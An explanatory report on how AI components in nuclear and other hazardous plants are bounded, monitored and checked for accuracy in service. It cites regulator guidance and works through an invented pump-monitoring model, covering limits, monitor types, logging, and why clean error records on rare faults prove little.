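# Runtime monitoring of AI in safety-critical plants: accuracy, drift, plant signals and manipulation

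## Why a tested AI component still has to be watched in service

Runtime monitoring is the continuous checking of a machine-learning system while it operates, as distinct from testing before installation. In a nuclear power station, a chemical works or another hazardous plant, such a system might forecast a temperature, flag a failing pump or suggest a change of speed. The AI component is the trained model and the software that runs it, and it is one part of a much larger plant system. A monitor is anything that watches the AI component, its inputs, its outputs or the plant around it, and can be as simple as an alarm on a pressure gauge.

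These industries test equipment thoroughly before relying on it. Those tests prove less about an AI component than about a valve or a conventional program, because of how the AI component gets its behaviour.

### Behaviour that comes from data

A programmer who wants an alarm for a hot bearing can write a rule that sounds it above 90 degrees, and another engineer can read and check that rule. With machine learning, nobody writes the rule. Engineers collect past examples, choose a type of model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) and run a training procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. For a temperature forecast, each example would pair the sensor readings at one moment with the temperature an hour later. Engineers then test the model on data that wasn't used in training.

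The London safety consultancy Adelard explains in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that the training data are in effect the specification. Nobody has written down the right output for every input, and if somebody could, a conventional program would probably be enough.

Tests can only sample an AI component's behaviour. Suppose a component reads 20 measurements, and engineers divide the range of each into ten bands. That gives 10^20 combinations, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about three million years to get through them. Engineers can interpolate between tests of ordinary machinery, because a beam that holds one tonne and three tonnes will also hold two. But Adelard warns that an AI model's output often varies irregularly with its inputs, so the model may handle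 two cases well and fail on one between them.

Most of those combinations never occur in a healthy plant, because flow, pressure and temperature move together. Real data therefore cover only a small part of the input space, which makes testing for normal running far more manageable. This helps much less when a sensor fails or a valve sticks, because the readings then fall outside that part. Adelard expects surprises to be more likely on inputs that the data represent poorly, and gives failures of neighbouring components as an example.

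A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An engineer correcting a conventional program edits a few lines and can usually say what else the edit affects. With an AI component, engineers change the data or the training algorithm and usually train again, which alters the behaviour on all inputs, including those the old version handled properly, so they have to repeat all the tests. The result is also limited to the plant conditions at the time of the test. As staff replace valves, river water warms and sensors age, the plant gradually stops resembling the one in the training data.

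### Fixed models and models that keep learning

A fixed model (Adelard's term is "pre-trained") does all its learning before deployment. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in operation, which is attractive in a plant whose conditions shift slowly. But somebody must then show that every change the model could make to its own behaviour is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases, so it assumes fixed models unless it states otherwise.

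Wear is another practical reason for caution. A bearing that deteriorates over six months runs slightly warmer each week. A model that keeps learning may come to treat the extra warmth as normal, and its output then no longer shows the fault. A fixed model keeps its original reference, so the gap between that reference and the bearing's temperature can keep growing until someone notices. But the plant still changes, so a fixed model goes out of date. Because it cannot correct itself, a person or system monitoring it from outside has to start the correction.

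### The regulators' 2024 paper

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out a joint view of these problems in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper offers principles for developers, plant operators and regulators to consider. According to its disclaimer, these are neither requirements nor guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two can still refuse it.

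The paper sorts uses of AI into four regions, by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how far the AI acts without a person.

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with limited human supervision or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: there may be more flexibility in deployment | Region two: people may have less time to step in, and the AI needs upkeep to prevent degraded performance |
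| **Failure could have a significant effect** | Region three: people can verify an output before acting on it, as with tools that help to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: people may be unable to verify an output in time, as with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

Systems in the top row can carry more risk than they appear to. The three regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and looks for jobs to cut. Less maintenance can mean more spurious turbine trips (sudden automatic shutdowns). A turbine trip can trip the reactor, and every reactor trip puts a demand on the protection systems. The tool can therefore raise the risk at the reactor, even though it only gives advice about maintenance and few people would call it a safety system.

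Engineers can count a relay's failures across thousands of units and put a probability into the plant's risk calculation. The regulators wrote in September 2024 that no method exists to quantify this probability for an AI component. The failures of a fixed model are systematic in principle, since the same input should fail again, but nobody can describe in advance which inputs those are. Adelard wrote in March 2026 that it is therefore more practical to treat the failures as random. However, many of the standard methods for random failures trace how a fault in one part affects the whole system, which is not possible with a trained model.

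The regulators therefore seek much of the assurance from simpler, independent systems around the component. A record of performance in service cannot supply the missing probability either, but it is evidence of how this component performs in this plant, under conditions the tests may not have included.

### Where plants use AI in late 2026

Most of the AI now used around nuclear plants works on documents. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff search records with Neutron Enterprise, a tool from Atomic Canyon. A plant representative likened it to a "copilot" and said it is not a "decision-maker", according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now".

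His company has since expanded its reach considerably. In August 2026, it and several industry groups announced NIVA, an assistant for the groups' member commercial plants, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported. NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

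AI is used in a similar way in licensing and design work. The US Department of Energy had an AI tool draft a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, which would typically take a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a specialist who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, told visitors to its Wyoming site in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check plans and designs. In the same article, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory said the tool gets 70 to 90% of the way and the expert is responsible for the rest. These uses are all searching, drafting and checking, and the published accounts describe no connection to plant controls.

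Condition monitoring means following measurements from equipment to catch deterioration before a breakdown. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 2025, lists it with fault diagnosis and anomaly detection among the classic applications of machine learning to reactors. There is little public evidence from named plants. Verdantix's *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI* reports that AI at the Limerick station in Pennsylvania flagged badly calibrated sensors before they forced costly power reductions, and that the operator, Constellation, is extending the pilot to its fleet. However, this source is a consultancy's blog post, and it gives projected savings of $80 million over three years rather than a count of missed faults or false alarms.

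Constellation and another operator, Southern Nuclear, also worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the core of a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. The IAEA gave the three companies an innovation award for it, according to a report carried alongside Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, but an award does not replace a published error rate.

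Nuclear plants will probably use more AI tools. Energiforsk's *Uses for big data in the Nordic nuclear power plants* (2026) advises Nordic operators to begin with pilot projects in predictive maintenance. In a project of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, regulators, operators and vendors rehearsed the approval of a hypothetical AI application that monitors live plant data for anomalies. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its outputs would not be enough where the safety stakes are high, and that the quality of the data needed its own assurance.

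Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA want AI to do more than advise. They are working towards a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER, a trade magazine. Under the regulators' scheme, the planned system would have much more autonomy than anything described above.

### The pump model

Consider an invented AI component, the pump model. No plant runs it, and every figure attached to it is made up. Once a minute it reads 20 sensor signals from a cooling-water pump and its surroundings, among them flow, pressure, vibration and several temperatures. From these it produces three outputs:

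- a prediction of the temperature of the pump's bearing one hour ahead;
- a recommended pump speed;
- a recommendation to inspect the pump, whenever it expects a fault.

Engineers train the invented pump model once and replace it only with a new version that has passed its own tests. The model has no connection to the pump's controls, so an operator reads each recommendation and decides whether to act. Adelard's scale of autonomy runs from information through advice and limited control to full autonomy. On that scale, the temperature forecast is information and the two recommendations are advice, which is also how Adelard classes predictive maintenance in general. In the regulators' scheme, the model belongs on the left-hand side, in region one if the plant can easily spare the pump and in region three if the pump cools something important to safety.

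CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC doubt that the operator is a sufficient monitor, because people who find a system usually right may stop checking it, and then they are no longer an effective backup. Adelard adds that people can keep trusting a system after its performance has declined. An operator who has seen a year of good forecasts will tend to believe the next one, even if the plant has since changed.

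### What the regulators want watched

The regulators call continuous monitoring essential and want it to cover both the AI system and the physical plant. For the AI system, they say monitoring "may involve" accuracy, error rates, computational efficiency, bias and signs of attack or manipulation, so these are examples rather than a checklist. Still, none of them can replace another, as a few failures of the invented pump model show.

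Here, accuracy means the average gap between the forecast and measured temperatures, and error rates are counts of missed faults and needless inspections. If the bearing runs cooler after an overhaul, every forecast may be four degrees too high. The average gap shows this problem, but the error counts stay at zero if no fault occurs and nobody inspects the pump without cause. Conversely, if a fault develops over 500 of the 525,600 minutes in a year and the pump model never recommends an inspection, the model is right for 99.9% of the year but misses the only fault.

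Bias, meaning a consistent error under particular conditions, can have little effect on the average error. Suppose the forecasts are off by one degree in ordinary running but six degrees too low at top speed, where the pump spends 2% of its time. The average error over the year is then 1.1 degrees instead of 1.0. Few people would investigate that difference, although a hot bearing may matter most at top speed.

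Computational efficiency affects how much warning an operator gets. If an overloaded computer delivers its forecasts 50 minutes late, an operator who expects an hour's warning gets ten minutes, even though each forecast still proves correct when somebody compares it with the log.

Manipulation can leave all of these figures unchanged. An intruder who alters the bearing-temperature signal before it reaches both the pump model and the plant's records can make the forecast and the recorded value agree perfectly while the bearing overheats. Better performance statistics would not reveal this, because they would be calculated from the same false signal. The regulators mention intrusion detection, access control and anomaly detection as measures against manipulation.

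Finally, the AI component can work as intended while the plant has a problem. For example, a pipe might leak downstream of the pump and leave the equipment at the far end short of cooling water, even though the bearing is healthy, the forecast is right and nobody has tampered with anything. Only a measurement of the plant itself, such as the flow beyond the leak, would show the problem.

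## Setting the system boundary and deciding what must be watched

Nobody can check every output of an AI component for every possible error, so engineers first try to reduce the number of errors that could do harm. They do this by setting a system boundary, which defines what the AI component can read, write and affect. A number on an operator's screen counts as something the component writes, because a person may act on it.

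CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that "boundaries can limit what would need to be monitored". How much a boundary reduces monitoring depends on the type of failure. A limit on pump speed can prevent the pump from running at a dangerous speed, but it does not stop a temperature forecast from being ten degrees too low.

### From connections to monitors

Engineers can work through the problem in four steps:

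1. List every input, output and user of the AI component.
2. Put a limit on each of them.
3. Ask which failures could still cause harm within those limits.
4. Assign a monitor to each of those failures.

It is easy to make the list of what to watch too short. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends an inventory that covers both the AI components and whatever relies on them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies for operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. Adelard considers a boundary around the technology alone to be limited, and would also include the people who supply data, the logs and documents that receive outputs, and anyone in the physical space that the system affects.

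Suppose the control-room operator and a maintenance planner both see the invented pump model's screen, and the planner starts cancelling routine inspections in months when the model has recommended none. The operator is the obvious user, but the planner belongs on the list too, because the model now affects the maintenance schedule, although nobody intended it to.

For the third step, Adelard suggests guidewords of the kind used in a hazard and operability study. In such a study, a team asks what would happen if there were more of each flow of material or data, less of it, or something else in its place. A team applying these guidewords to the recommended speed would consider speeds that are too high or too low. It could add "late" and "reversing" to find problems that depend on timing.

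The list needs updating as the plant changes. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two uses of AI together. ONR concluded that not every change requires full revalidation, and it wants an impact assessment to determine what each change affects. With an up-to-date list, an engineer who replaces a vibration sensor can look up which outputs, limits and monitors depend on it.

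### Ways to limit an AI component

Engineers can begin by restricting what the component reads. The three regulators mention this for efficiency, since unrestricted data sources can overload hardware with fixed processing capacity. Restricting inputs also helps monitoring, because every extra signal comes from another sensor that can fail or that an intruder can alter. But if engineers removed signals from the invented pump model, it would lose any warning they carried. A conventional program can reject impossible values in the remaining signals, such as a bearing temperature of 900 degrees. If it checked each value separately, though, it would still accept full flow from a stopped pump.

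A component's design can limit its outputs. Adelard's example is a component that can only produce 16-bit integers. This restricts it to 65,536 values, but doesn't by itself make any of them safe. A conventional system that caps or rejects values outside a chosen range, as the regulators suggest, is usually more useful. It should run separately, so that a fault or an update in the AI component cannot change the limit.

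However, a cap can hide a failure. If the pump model recommended 140% speed and a controller delivered 100%, the pump would run normally and nobody might notice that the model had gone wrong. The plant should therefore record both the original recommendation and the capped value.

A physical stop can limit an output without relying on software. Adelard mentions a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow, and a robot confined to an area where it can't cause a hazard. An intruder who took over every computer in the plant still couldn't push the valve past a steel stop. But an operator who needed more flow in an emergency couldn't either, so a stop suits limits that nobody should ever need to exceed.

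Isolation means separating the AI component from systems it doesn't need to influence, especially protection systems. In the invented plant, a conventional trip with its own sensor and wiring shuts the pump down when the bearing gets too hot. No output of the pump model can disable that trip. Adelard warns that this kind of independence must be demonstrated very carefully, because one system can influence another through the people who use them, even without a physical connection. For example, an AI tool that only summarises logs may still lead an operator to the wrong diagnosis.

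If the AI computer logs in to the control network to fetch data, that network needs a permanent way in, which an attacker could also use. CISA prefers a push-based design, in which a computer inside the control network sends the data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the network. For data that must reach business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and a holding area that staff can audit. A data diode can enforce the direction in hardware, typically with a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the receiving end.

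One-way transfer protects the controls from the AI system, but false readings can still reach the AI system through the link. If the transfer stalls, the invented pump model might keep making forecasts from readings that are 40 minutes old, so something has to check the time stamps. An operator can also enter a bad recommendation from the AI system into the controls by hand.

CISA asks for extensive monitoring even when an AI system can only read plant data. In its example of a predictive maintenance system, staff would use statistical checks to find outliers in the predicted downtime, follow performance on a dashboard, log all inputs and outputs, and regularly test the system's resistance to attack.

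Finally, engineers can divide the AI component into modules, each with one well-defined function. The regulators expect this to contain errors within a module and make their causes easier to trace. If the pump model had separate modules for temperature, speed and inspections, the plant could withdraw a faulty inspection module and keep the forecasts. ONR also found that a model can be easier to validate if it performs a single task and learns from labelled examples.

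But modules that look separate on a diagram can still go wrong together, as all three would if they read the same broken vibration sensor. A module can also fail when engineers reuse it elsewhere. The regulators describe a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role, until someone wants to use it in a room of safety equipment. That room may differ from anything in the system's training data, so the boundary should specify where a module may operate as well as what it may do.

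### Tolerating any output or detecting the wrong ones

Adelard distinguishes between a system that can tolerate any output of its AI component and one that has to detect wrong outputs. A tolerant system keeps operating without checking whether outputs are correct, because engineers have shown that the plant stays safe whatever the component does. To show this, they must know the full range of outputs and demonstrate that every combination is acceptable, which is only likely to be feasible when the outputs are simple or physically constrained.

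If a plant cannot tolerate every output its AI might produce, it needs a way to detect the bad ones and a fallback, either conventional automation or manual operation, that can take over. The monitor can usually check only whether an output is plausible, because nobody has specified the correct output for every input.

The exception is a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An AI system might propose a thousand designs for a component, and conventional software could test each one before anybody builds it. Adelard thinks AI may be justifiable here even with a very high failure rate, because one good design is enough.

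Physics can provide a partial check in other cases. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in NEA's rehearsal of an AI approval wanted several different barriers for high-stakes decisions, possibly including rules or physics models that corroborate the AI's output. For the invented pump model, a simple calculation of the heat entering and leaving the bearing could provide a second forecast. But if that calculation is only accurate to within eight degrees, it cannot reveal a five-degree error in the pump model.

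Showing that a plant can tolerate an AI component's errors does not show that the component is useful. As Adelard points out, a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. UK operators have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so they would also need to show that the AI component is preferable to a conventional alternative. For that reason, they may want to keep measuring its performance even if no error could cause an accident.

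### Speed limits for the pump model

Suppose the operator in the invented plant types each accepted speed into a conventional controller. The controller keeps the pump between 90 and 100% of full speed and changes it by no more than 1 percentage point a minute. If a safety analysis shows that every speed in this range and every permitted sequence of changes is safe, the plant can tolerate whatever speed the pump model recommends, so no monitor has to catch a dangerous one.

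Having to cover sequences adds a lot of work to that analysis. If the pump starts at 95% and each minute its speed can rise by one point, fall by one point or stay the same, there are more than 10^28 possible sequences in an hour. Nobody can test them individually, so engineers would have to identify the worst cases, such as the longest stay at 90% or the most frequent reversals, and argue that all the others are milder.

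The analysis also depends on the state of the plant. A speed of 90% may provide enough cooling when the river is cold but too little when it is warm or when a second pump is out of service. Someone therefore has to check that the plant still meets the assumptions behind the limits. The controller also needs periodic tests, because the analysis holds only if the controller enforces the limits. These checks are far simpler than judging whether each recommended speed is right.

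Other failures remain possible within the limits. Adelard warns that AI components can be unusually sensitive to noise in their inputs, so the output may oscillate even when the underlying signal is constant. Engineers call this hunting. If the operator accepted every recommendation, the invented pump could swing from 90 to 100% and back 72 times a day, or go up and down by a single percentage point 720 times a day. Every speed would be safe, but the repeated changes could wear out the pump and its motor early, and the resulting changes in pressure might trip other equipment.

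Limiting the controller to one change an hour would cut changes to at most 24 a day. The pump would then respond more slowly when conditions really changed, and small swings could continue. Counting reversals would show whether hunting was still a problem.

The limits on speed do not affect the recommendations to inspect. If the pump model misses a fault, the bearing may deteriorate until the separate high-temperature trip stops the pump. If the model recommends too many inspections, staff will repeatedly take a healthy pump out of service and open it up, with some risk of damaging it or reassembling it badly. A cap on extra inspections would limit this downtime and risk, but could also block a correct recommendation.

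Adelard observes that tighter limits make an AI component easier to monitor but less useful. In a simple circuit, a centrifugal pump's power demand varies roughly with the cube of its speed. At 90% speed, the invented pump would therefore need about 73% of its full power, so the largest possible saving is about 27%. If engineers narrowed the range to 99–100%, the safety analysis would be much easier, but the saving would be at most about 3%. If they allowed speeds down to 70%, the saving could reach about 66%, but they would have to show that the plant stays safe with far less cooling water.

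A plant should also ask whether it needs AI to get the saving. Staff could compare the energy the pump used with what it would have used if its speed had come from a fixed table based on river temperature. If the table did almost as well, it would be the better choice, because an engineer can check every entry.

### Harm that goes around the limits

An AI component that isn't connected to any controls can still cause harm by influencing people's decisions. In the regulators' example, a tool that looks for turbine maintenance to cut can lead to extra trips. A system boundary drawn around only the software would contain just a list of suggestions, which would not look dangerous.

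If engineers extend the boundary to the maintenance schedule, they can limit the harm in advance, for example by preventing the tool from proposing cuts to maintenance on any equipment whose failure can trip the turbine. They would then watch the trips themselves, but this would reveal a problem slowly. If a turbine averages one spurious trip every two years, chance alone would produce two or more in roughly a quarter of two-year periods, so a second trip would be weak evidence against the tool. Worn parts found during the remaining maintenance would probably give an earlier warning.

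Other steps in a process can also stop an error. In some of the uses ONR examined, machine learning had a minor role and later steps partly mitigated its failures. Engineers have to follow the output all the way to the plant to learn whether a later step stops an error or passes it on.

The regulators' claim about boundaries therefore holds for failures that can do harm only through an output with a safe limit. It is weaker for failures that act through people, accumulate over time or come from outside the component. It also rests more on engineering reasoning than on experience, since as of April 2026 ONR knew of only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

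### Safe, effective and operational regions

Even a well-bounded component needs defined conditions in which people may use it. Adelard describes three overlapping regions. In the safe region, the system containing the AI remains safe, according to its safety requirements and hazard analysis. In the effective region, the supplier has specified and tested the system and knows that it works well. The operational envelope covers the conditions expected in normal use and should lie entirely inside both other regions. This report uses the corresponding term "operating envelope" for the range of plant conditions and outputs within which the AI component is permitted to work.

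For example, suppose the invented pump model's operating envelope ends at a river temperature of 22 degrees, its effective region at 24 and its safe region at 27. The safe region ends there because above 27 degrees the lowest permitted pump speed no longer provides enough cooling.

- At 23 degrees, the river is outside the envelope, but the model is still safe and effective. Staff should know about it, though the situation may resolve itself without any intervention.
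- At 25 degrees, every permitted speed is still safe, but nobody has shown that the forecasts are reliable. The operator should stop relying on them.
- At 28 degrees, the limits on speed no longer guarantee safety. The controller needs a higher minimum speed, or the plant has to switch to its fallback.

Real regions have many dimensions and much less regular boundaries. River temperature, flow, pump wear and the number of pumps in service all interact, and a model may work at each extreme separately but fail when two extremes occur together. Adelard adds that engineers may be unable to define the envelope fully or show that the effective region covers all of it. The model can also still fail in isolated cases inside the effective region.

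### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard sorts automated monitors by what they observe. Environment monitors check the inputs and operating conditions, health monitors check the internal state of the AI component, and behaviour monitors check its outputs. Adelard finds a significant weakness in each type.

An environment monitor needs a definition of acceptable conditions that a computer can check. A maximum river temperature is easy to check, while "normal operation" is not. The training data may also cover the permitted conditions unevenly, with thousands of examples from summer and only a few from start-up. Statistical methods can look for inputs unlike the training data, but they depend on that same data, so they share many of the component's problems. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them at present.

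Engineers can partly avoid this problem by choosing a narrower envelope that is easier to check. Nuclear News reports that participants in NEA's exercise suggested similarly tight boundaries to stop an AI application from working beyond its training conditions. The strictest envelope would permit only inputs that engineers had already tested, but Adelard notes that this would sacrifice much of the benefit of AI, which is its ability to handle untested cases. Sometimes engineers can change the plant's conditions instead, for example by installing better lighting for a camera system.

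Health monitors often use a confidence value. Developers can train a model to produce one alongside its main output, derive one from the strength of the output signal, or change the inputs slightly and check whether the output stays stable. The monitor is nearly always part of the AI component or dependent on it, so a single fault can affect both. A stable output can also be wrong. If the invented pump model forecasts four degrees too high after an overhaul, small changes to its inputs may produce the same error every time. Adelard warns against treating confidence values as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

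Behaviour monitors can be simple and independent, which makes them attractive in a safety-critical plant. A few lines of conventional code can reject a forecast of 400 degrees. But these monitors often miss wrong answers that look reasonable. If the bearing is going to reach 85 degrees and the pump model forecasts 68, the monitor raises no alarm because both values are within the normal range. Narrower bounds would catch more errors, but they would also reject correct forecasts of unusual events, which are the forecasts an operator most needs.

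These weaknesses are a good reason to set firm limits before choosing monitors. Monitors are least reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or errors look plausible, but a speed limit or physical stop works as well in those cases as in any other. Plant measurements can cover some of the remaining gaps because they don't rely on data reported by the AI component. The four steps might produce the following table for the invented pump model.

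| Failure | Possible consequence | Boundary | Remaining monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recommends a dangerous speed | Too little cooling, or damage to the pump | The controller allows only 90 to 100% speed and changes of 1 point a minute | No check on each recommendation for safety; periodic tests of the controller, and checks that plant conditions match the safety analysis |
| The recommended speed hunts between the limits | Early wear | The limit on the rate of change slows large swings | Count of speed reversals, with vibration readings |
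| Changes in speed disturb other equipment | Extra trips and demands on protection systems | The speed limits reduce the disturbance but may not prevent it | Pressure readings, and a record of trips and their causes |
| The model misses a developing fault | Bearing damage and sudden loss of the pump | Routine inspections continue; an independent trip stops the pump if the bearing overheats | Inspection findings and direct vibration readings |
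| The model recommends needless inspections | Lost pump availability and possible maintenance errors | Cap on extra inspections, which a supervisor can override | Share of recommended inspections that find nothing |
| The temperature forecast is wrong | The operator acts too late or without cause | The forecast cannot change any plant setting directly | Comparison with the measured temperature an hour later |
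| Data arrive late or stop arriving | Forecasts describe an earlier state of the pump | The display hides forecasts that use old data | Check of time stamps and missing values |
| An intruder alters a sensor signal | Forecasts and records agree but are both false | One-way transfer closes the route from the AI system to the controls, but does not protect the sensors | Intrusion detection and a separate measurement |
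| A pipe leaks downstream of the pump | Equipment runs short of cooling water | None, because the leak is outside the AI component's control | Flow measurement beyond the leak |

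## Tracking accuracy when faults are rare and the truth comes late

Several of the monitors chosen for the invented pump model compare its outputs with confirmed outcomes, such as the temperature measured later. A confirmed outcome is what a later measurement or inspection shows to be true for a case on which the AI component gave an output. Staff need enough confirmed outcomes to calculate an error rate, but a well-run plant has few faults, and months may pass before anyone finds one.

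### What to put in the log

To match an output with an outcome months later, the plant needs a record made at the time. One record for the invented pump model might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 |
| Inputs | All 20 readings as the model received them, each with its own time stamp |
| Output | Forecast of 78.2 degrees for 15:05; recommended speed 94%; fault score 0.31, so no inspection |
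| Model version | 2.3 |
| Operator action | Kept the speed at 96% |
| Confirmed temperature | 79.0 degrees, added at 15:05 |
| Confirmed condition | No wear, added on 9 June after a routine inspection |

Engineers should keep the inputs exactly as the model received them. Plant archives often compress or correct old readings, and a model rerun on those values may give a different output from the one the operator saw. The inputs need little storage, since 20 readings a minute come to about 10.5 million a year, or less than 100 megabytes at eight bytes each.

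The fault score is worth keeping even when it leads to no recommendation. If the model recommends an inspection at a score of 0.5, engineers can use the stored scores to work out how many faults a threshold of 0.3 would have caught and how many needless inspections it would have prompted.

The version number prevents staff from crediting a new model with an old model's record. It also means that a plant that replaces its model every year has to restart the count each time.

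Staff need a way to enter "unknown" as an outcome. If the software treats an empty field as "no fault", every pump that nobody has opened counts as a success for the model. Staff should also record each outcome as a new dated entry instead of overwriting earlier ones, so that a reviewer can see what people knew when they acted.

### Quick truth and slow truth

The invented pump model makes 1,440 temperature forecasts a day, and staff can check each one against a thermometer reading an hour later. They should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that the bearing will stay at its present temperature. On a steady day, that rule may be right to within a degree, so a small average error is little evidence that the model forecasts well.

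Operators may not learn about a fault for months. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the NRC, describes the US rules for inservice testing, the periodic testing of installed equipment. Operators must test the pumps covered by these rules every three months, for at least two minutes each time. In one such test, staff adjust the flow until the pressure difference across the pump is close to a reference value, then compare the flow with its own reference value. If a fault starts the day after a test, nearly three months may pass before the next test. A pump may also pass a test while a bearing is just beginning to wear.

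In slides from May 2026, the NRC (2026) contrasts this traditional periodic testing with condition monitoring, which can assess equipment continuously. A plant that replaced the tests with a monitoring model would lose one of its few independent sources of confirmed outcomes, and with it much of its ability to tell whether the model still worked.

No outcome ever confirms that the recommended speed was right, because the pump can run at only one speed at a time and nobody learns directly how it would have performed at another.

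Accurate temperature forecasts, which can be checked within hours, are weak evidence that a model's inspection recommendations, which take longer to verify, are correct. A failing bearing is often already warm, so a model that uses the current temperature can forecast the next hour well without detecting the fault. The plant therefore needs separate records for the forecasts and the inspection recommendations.

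### Counting errors

A false positive is a recommendation to inspect a healthy pump. A false negative is a fault for which the model made no recommendation. Three rates follow from the counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its recommendations that turn out to be right.

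Before measuring accuracy, engineers have to decide what counts as a case and how early a warning must come. A warning ten minutes before a bearing seizes shouldn't count as a success if the maintenance team needs a week.

Suppose that the invented plant counts in pump-days (one pump observed for one day) and that a fault is present on 1 pump-day in 1,000. The pump model has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Over 100,000 pump-days, the expected counts are:

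| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends inspection** | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| **Model does not** | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 recommendations are correct, a precision of about 9%. Healthy days so outnumber faulty ones that even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct recommendations. False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because operators may stop taking the recommendations seriously.

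Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the precision would still be about 9%. Engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1% to make half the recommendations right.

Precision also depends on how common faults are in the data. If a supplier tests the same model on equal numbers of healthy and faulty cases, it will measure a precision of about 99%. That figure is correct for the test, but the lower figure is the correct one for the plant. Sensitivity and the false positive rate measured in the test are more likely to hold in the plant, as long as the faults and healthy operation are similar in both.

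Overall accuracy doesn't help here because, as in the earlier example, a model that never recommended an inspection would score 99.9%, higher than the pump model's 99.0%.

Counting pump-days can also overstate the evidence. If each fault lasts ten days, the 100 faulty days represent only ten faults, and the model may have caught each on its first day or its ninth. Counting separate faults and warnings, with the dates of both, is more informative.

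### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the hypothetical pump model has flagged all of the last 30 faults. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of flagging all 30 would be (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, this record is still compatible with a model that misses nearly one fault in ten.

If no errors have been seen, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. The limit is 10% for 30 faults, and about 3,000 error-free cases are needed to bring it below 1 in 1,000. With one error, about 4,700 cases are needed, and with two, about 6,300.

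If one pump has a new fault every 1,000 days, it takes 82 years to produce 30 faults. A fleet of 40 such pumps would produce 30 in about two years, but pooling them is valid only if the pumps are similar enough that a result on one is evidence about another.

The cases must also be independent. The pump model makes 3,000 temperature forecasts in 50 hours, but forecasts a minute apart share the same weather, the same bearing and nearly the same readings. If one is right, the next almost certainly is too. Fifty hours of accurate forecasts in March are very weak evidence that the model will be accurate in August.

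### What the NRC's pump studies measured

Two studies that the NRC published in 2025 show that reported performance figures can differ widely from the ones an operator needs. Both studies used training simulators instead of plant data.

*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) presents a fault detector for the recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core. A neural network trained on four hours of normal full-power running reproduces seven plant signals. A large error indicates that something unusual is happening, and a second network identifies the fault.

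They tested the pair on 27 simulated runs with pump runaways and seal failures of different severities. The detector found all 27 faults, after 7.4 seconds on average, and the second network identified each one correctly. By the calculation above, 27 successes would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 10.5%, even if the runs had been a random sample of real faults. But the researchers chose the same six malfunctions that they used to train the second network, and each began instantaneously. When they tried a seventh, a leaking heat exchanger tube, the detector could not tell it from normal running, probably because none of the seven signals responded to it.

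Villarreal and colleagues give no false positive rate. Their first alarm limit sometimes flagged normal data, so they doubled it. The 27 runs included only about eight and a half hours of normal running before the first malfunctions. Even if the detector had raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could still be about one every three hours. They also measured detection time as an absolute difference, so an alarm 40 seconds before a malfunction would have counted the same as one 40 seconds after it.

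Godbole and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the size of a leak at a heat exchanger that helps cool a reactor coolant pump's bearings. For leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute, the network's average error was about 0.02 gallons a minute. They also calculated the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, and R², the share of the variation in the leak rate that the predictions account for. R² was at least 0.9997 in every case.

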